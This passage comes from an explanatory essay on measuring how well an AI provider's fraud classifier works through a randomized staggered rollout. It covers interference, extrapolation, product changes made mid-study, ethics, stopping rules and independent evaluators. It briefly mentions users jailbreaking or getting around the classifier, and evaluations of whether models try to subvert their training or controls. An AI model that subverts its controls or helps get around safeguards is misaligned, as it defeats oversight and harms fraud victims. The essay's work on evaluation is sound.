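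The test assumes that outside events affect all accounts equally and that treatment at one stage has no effect on behaviour at the next. The second assumption fails if offenders learn from refusals. If they find a way round the classifier by week 3, misuse among treated accounts rises and the gap narrows, which could hide displacement. The provider should also look for direct signs of displacement, such as wave 4 accounts that suddenly have a new device and a new pattern of requests.

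Another of their tests needs neither assumption. The analyst guesses which accounts might affect which others, for example those that buy access from the same reseller, and treats them as neighbours. The analyst then tests whether misuse changed more in accounts whose neighbours had just got the classifier, and reshuffles the neighbours' waves to see how large a difference chance would produce. A bad guess makes real interference harder to find but doesn't cause false alarms. In simulations on a friendship network of 1,657 people, the test was more likely to detect interference with data from several stages than with data from one.

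### Estimating the effect of full coverage

A provider deciding whether to keep the classifier wants to know how much misuse there would be if every account had it, compared with none. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, estimate this without a map of who affects whom. Let F(x) be the average outcome across all accounts when a randomly chosen share x has the classifier. The target is F(1) − F(0). If F is a straight line, two measurements are enough:

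effect = [F(0.5) − F(0)] / 0.5 = (9.5 − 10) / 0.5 = −1

If F is a curve, the analyst fits a polynomial instead, which takes one more measurement for each extra degree.

In the example, the forecast is 9 misusing accounts per 10,000 at full coverage, but the actual figure in week 4 is 8. The line stops fitting at full coverage because displaced offenders need a waiting account, and by week 4 none are left. Cortez and colleagues say their approach does not generally handle such thresholds. The forecast may still be useful. If the offenders who run out of borrowed accounts move to another company's model, the classifier has prevented a net 1 case per 10,000 across all services, as the line predicts. That is less than the fall of 2 in the provider's own logs and the simple gap of 3 in week 2.

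When the provider extrapolates to full coverage, any error in the measured change doubles if coverage was 50% and grows tenfold if it was 10%. The method also compares different weeks, so a new jailbreak in week 2 would look like an effect of the classifier. Cortez and colleagues suggest using untreated units to remove such trends, but here displacement changes the untreated accounts too. The provider should use the result to check the simple comparison, not to replace it.

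Releasing the classifier in random order makes its effect on misuse much easier to estimate. *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) offers a method for treatments that were not randomly assigned, but it requires knowing how the units are connected and assumes that the treatment has the same effect on all of them. A provider seldom knows which fraudsters talk to each other, and a classifier surely affects a bored teenager and a professional scammer differently.

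### Facebook changes its algorithm during an experiment

Random assignment does not protect a study from mid-study changes to the product. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment that researchers ran with Facebook on its news feed in autumn 2020. Randomly chosen users got a feed with the newest posts first, and the comparison group kept the usual algorithm. The newest-first group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual algorithm seemed to reduce exposure to it.

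The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, spanning the US presidential election. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Facebook made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its algorithm during that time. The changes were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. They altered the control group's feed, and the published study of the experiment did not report them.

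Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% from election day. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed, so if the newest-first feed scores 100, the algorithmic feed scores 59.1. If emergency measures had cut that score by 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have scored roughly 59.1 / 0.76 = 78, which is 22% below the newest-first feed instead of 40.9%.

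That figure is only an illustration, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop began 40 days into the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate of the drop. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their lottery was sound, and it gives a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn, but we can't assume that the result also describes Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month.

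The same thing could happen to the fraud classifier. Suppose that in week 2 the provider retrains the underlying model to refuse more scams, and misuse in the waiting accounts drops from 10 per 10,000 to 6. If the classifier then reduces it only to 5.5, the measured effect will be 0.5, where a week earlier it would have been 2. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the effect of adding the classifier to different models.

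The provider should therefore freeze other changes to the model and its safeguards for the four weeks, if it can. If a dangerous jailbreak appears, it should fix the problem for every wave at once, record the time to the minute, and report results from before and after the fix separately. Guess and colleagues registered their plan in advance. But platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, as Bagchi and colleagues observe, and the exact timing of most of the 63 changes is still not public. A provider that publishes its analysis plan should also publish its list of changes.

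### Whether it is right to make accounts wait

If the classifier prevents 2 cases a week per 10,000 accounts, covering all 2.1 million accounts prevents 420 a week. In the four-wave schedule the average account waits a week and a half, so the rollout allows about 630 cases that an immediate release would have stopped. The people harmed are mostly victims of fraud. Unlike patients in a drug trial, they haven't agreed to take a risk and don't know that the study exists.

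The delay is easiest to defend when the provider could not have covered everyone anyway. The Gambia phased in its hepatitis B vaccine partly because it could not yet vaccinate every infant. A classifier can need a lot of computing power, and staff have to answer complaints from honest users after each wave. If the provider can cover only half of the accounts in week 2, choosing them by lottery does no more harm than any other order, unless the provider already knows which accounts are most dangerous. A provider that could switch on the classifier for everyone tomorrow needs a different justification.

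Real doubt about the classifier's benefit can justify releasing it in random order. Suppose it wrongly blocks something in 1% of accounts each week, which is 21,000 accounts, or 50 for every case of misuse it prevents. Some of those users will be bank employees writing fraud warnings. If the classifier turns out to prevent nothing, they will have been blocked for no reason, and the provider may have neglected a better safeguard. The doubt has to be about whether the benefit outweighs the harm, and the silent run may already have settled part of that question.

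Accounts waiting for the classifier serve as the control group and should keep all existing safeguards. The provider should also continue to ban offenders and warn victims in every wave. This may reduce the measured effect, but the smaller effect is the relevant one because the provider is deciding whether to add the classifier to those safeguards.

The plan also needs rules for stopping early. The provider should withdraw the classifier if it blocks too many honest users, and release it to everyone if it works far better than expected. Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, to about 11% for three looks at accumulating data, each at the 5% level. Medical trials often deal with this by stopping early for benefit only if the p-value is below 0.001. Xiong and colleagues' adaptive design instead stops when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. It uses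 separate sets of units for separate tasks so that the decision to stop does not distort the final result. In simulations using four real datasets, including flu rates and grocery spending, their designs cut the cost of an experiment by more than half compared with fixed ones, but none of those datasets involved people trying to evade the treatment.

Some harms are too serious to justify a control group. If a provider has good reason to think a safeguard would stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, it should apply the safeguard to every account at once. Little knowledge is lost, because several catastrophes would have to occur before a study could measure the effect. Sexual images of children are a harder case, because attempts can be common enough that a staggered rollout might produce a precise estimate. It would still be wrong to leave accounts without a working safeguard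 to get that estimate. The provider can instead replay old requests with and without the safeguard, or look for a sudden drop in attempts at the minute it starts everywhere.

### Who could check the result

The provider has an interest in a good result and controls all the data. Until recently, outside evaluators had little freedom to contradict a company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in June 2026 that its report on the GPT-5.6 Sol model had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team (METR, 2026).

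The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. The company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

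In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

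| Evaluator and company | Access | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | Risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the OpenAI pilots. Both deal with the behavior of models, whereas a rollout study examines the behavior of users. An evaluator who is allowed to examine a model in training may not be allowed to see which accounts asked for help with fraud. The consulting firm Accenture's work for Anthropic is closer to a rollout study because it includes testing safeguards. But Anthropic's *Partnering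 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

To check the fraud study, an evaluator would need the secret key, the list of linked groups, the coverage log, the record of other changes and the analysis code. With these, the evaluator could recompute every account's wave and rerun the main test on the provider's computers without learning any customer's name. Checking the outcome would take more access, because the evaluator would have to draw a random sample of conversations from each wave and label them without knowing which wave they came from.

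The report can still be useful with some redactions. The provider has a good reason to hide the wordings that its classifier misses, but no comparable reason to hide the estimated effect, the confidence interval, the number of accounts in each wave or any departure from the plan. Before anyone knows the result, the contract should rule out redacting these. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. With that right, an evaluator could at least tell readers if a provider refused to share the coverage log.

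The evaluator should also arrive before the lottery. An evaluator who came only at the end could repeat the calculations, but would have to take the provider's word that it had defined the linked groups and the outcome measure before it saw the data. A six-week visit would be too short, because the two silent weeks and four waves would leave no time for analysis. Four months would be enough.
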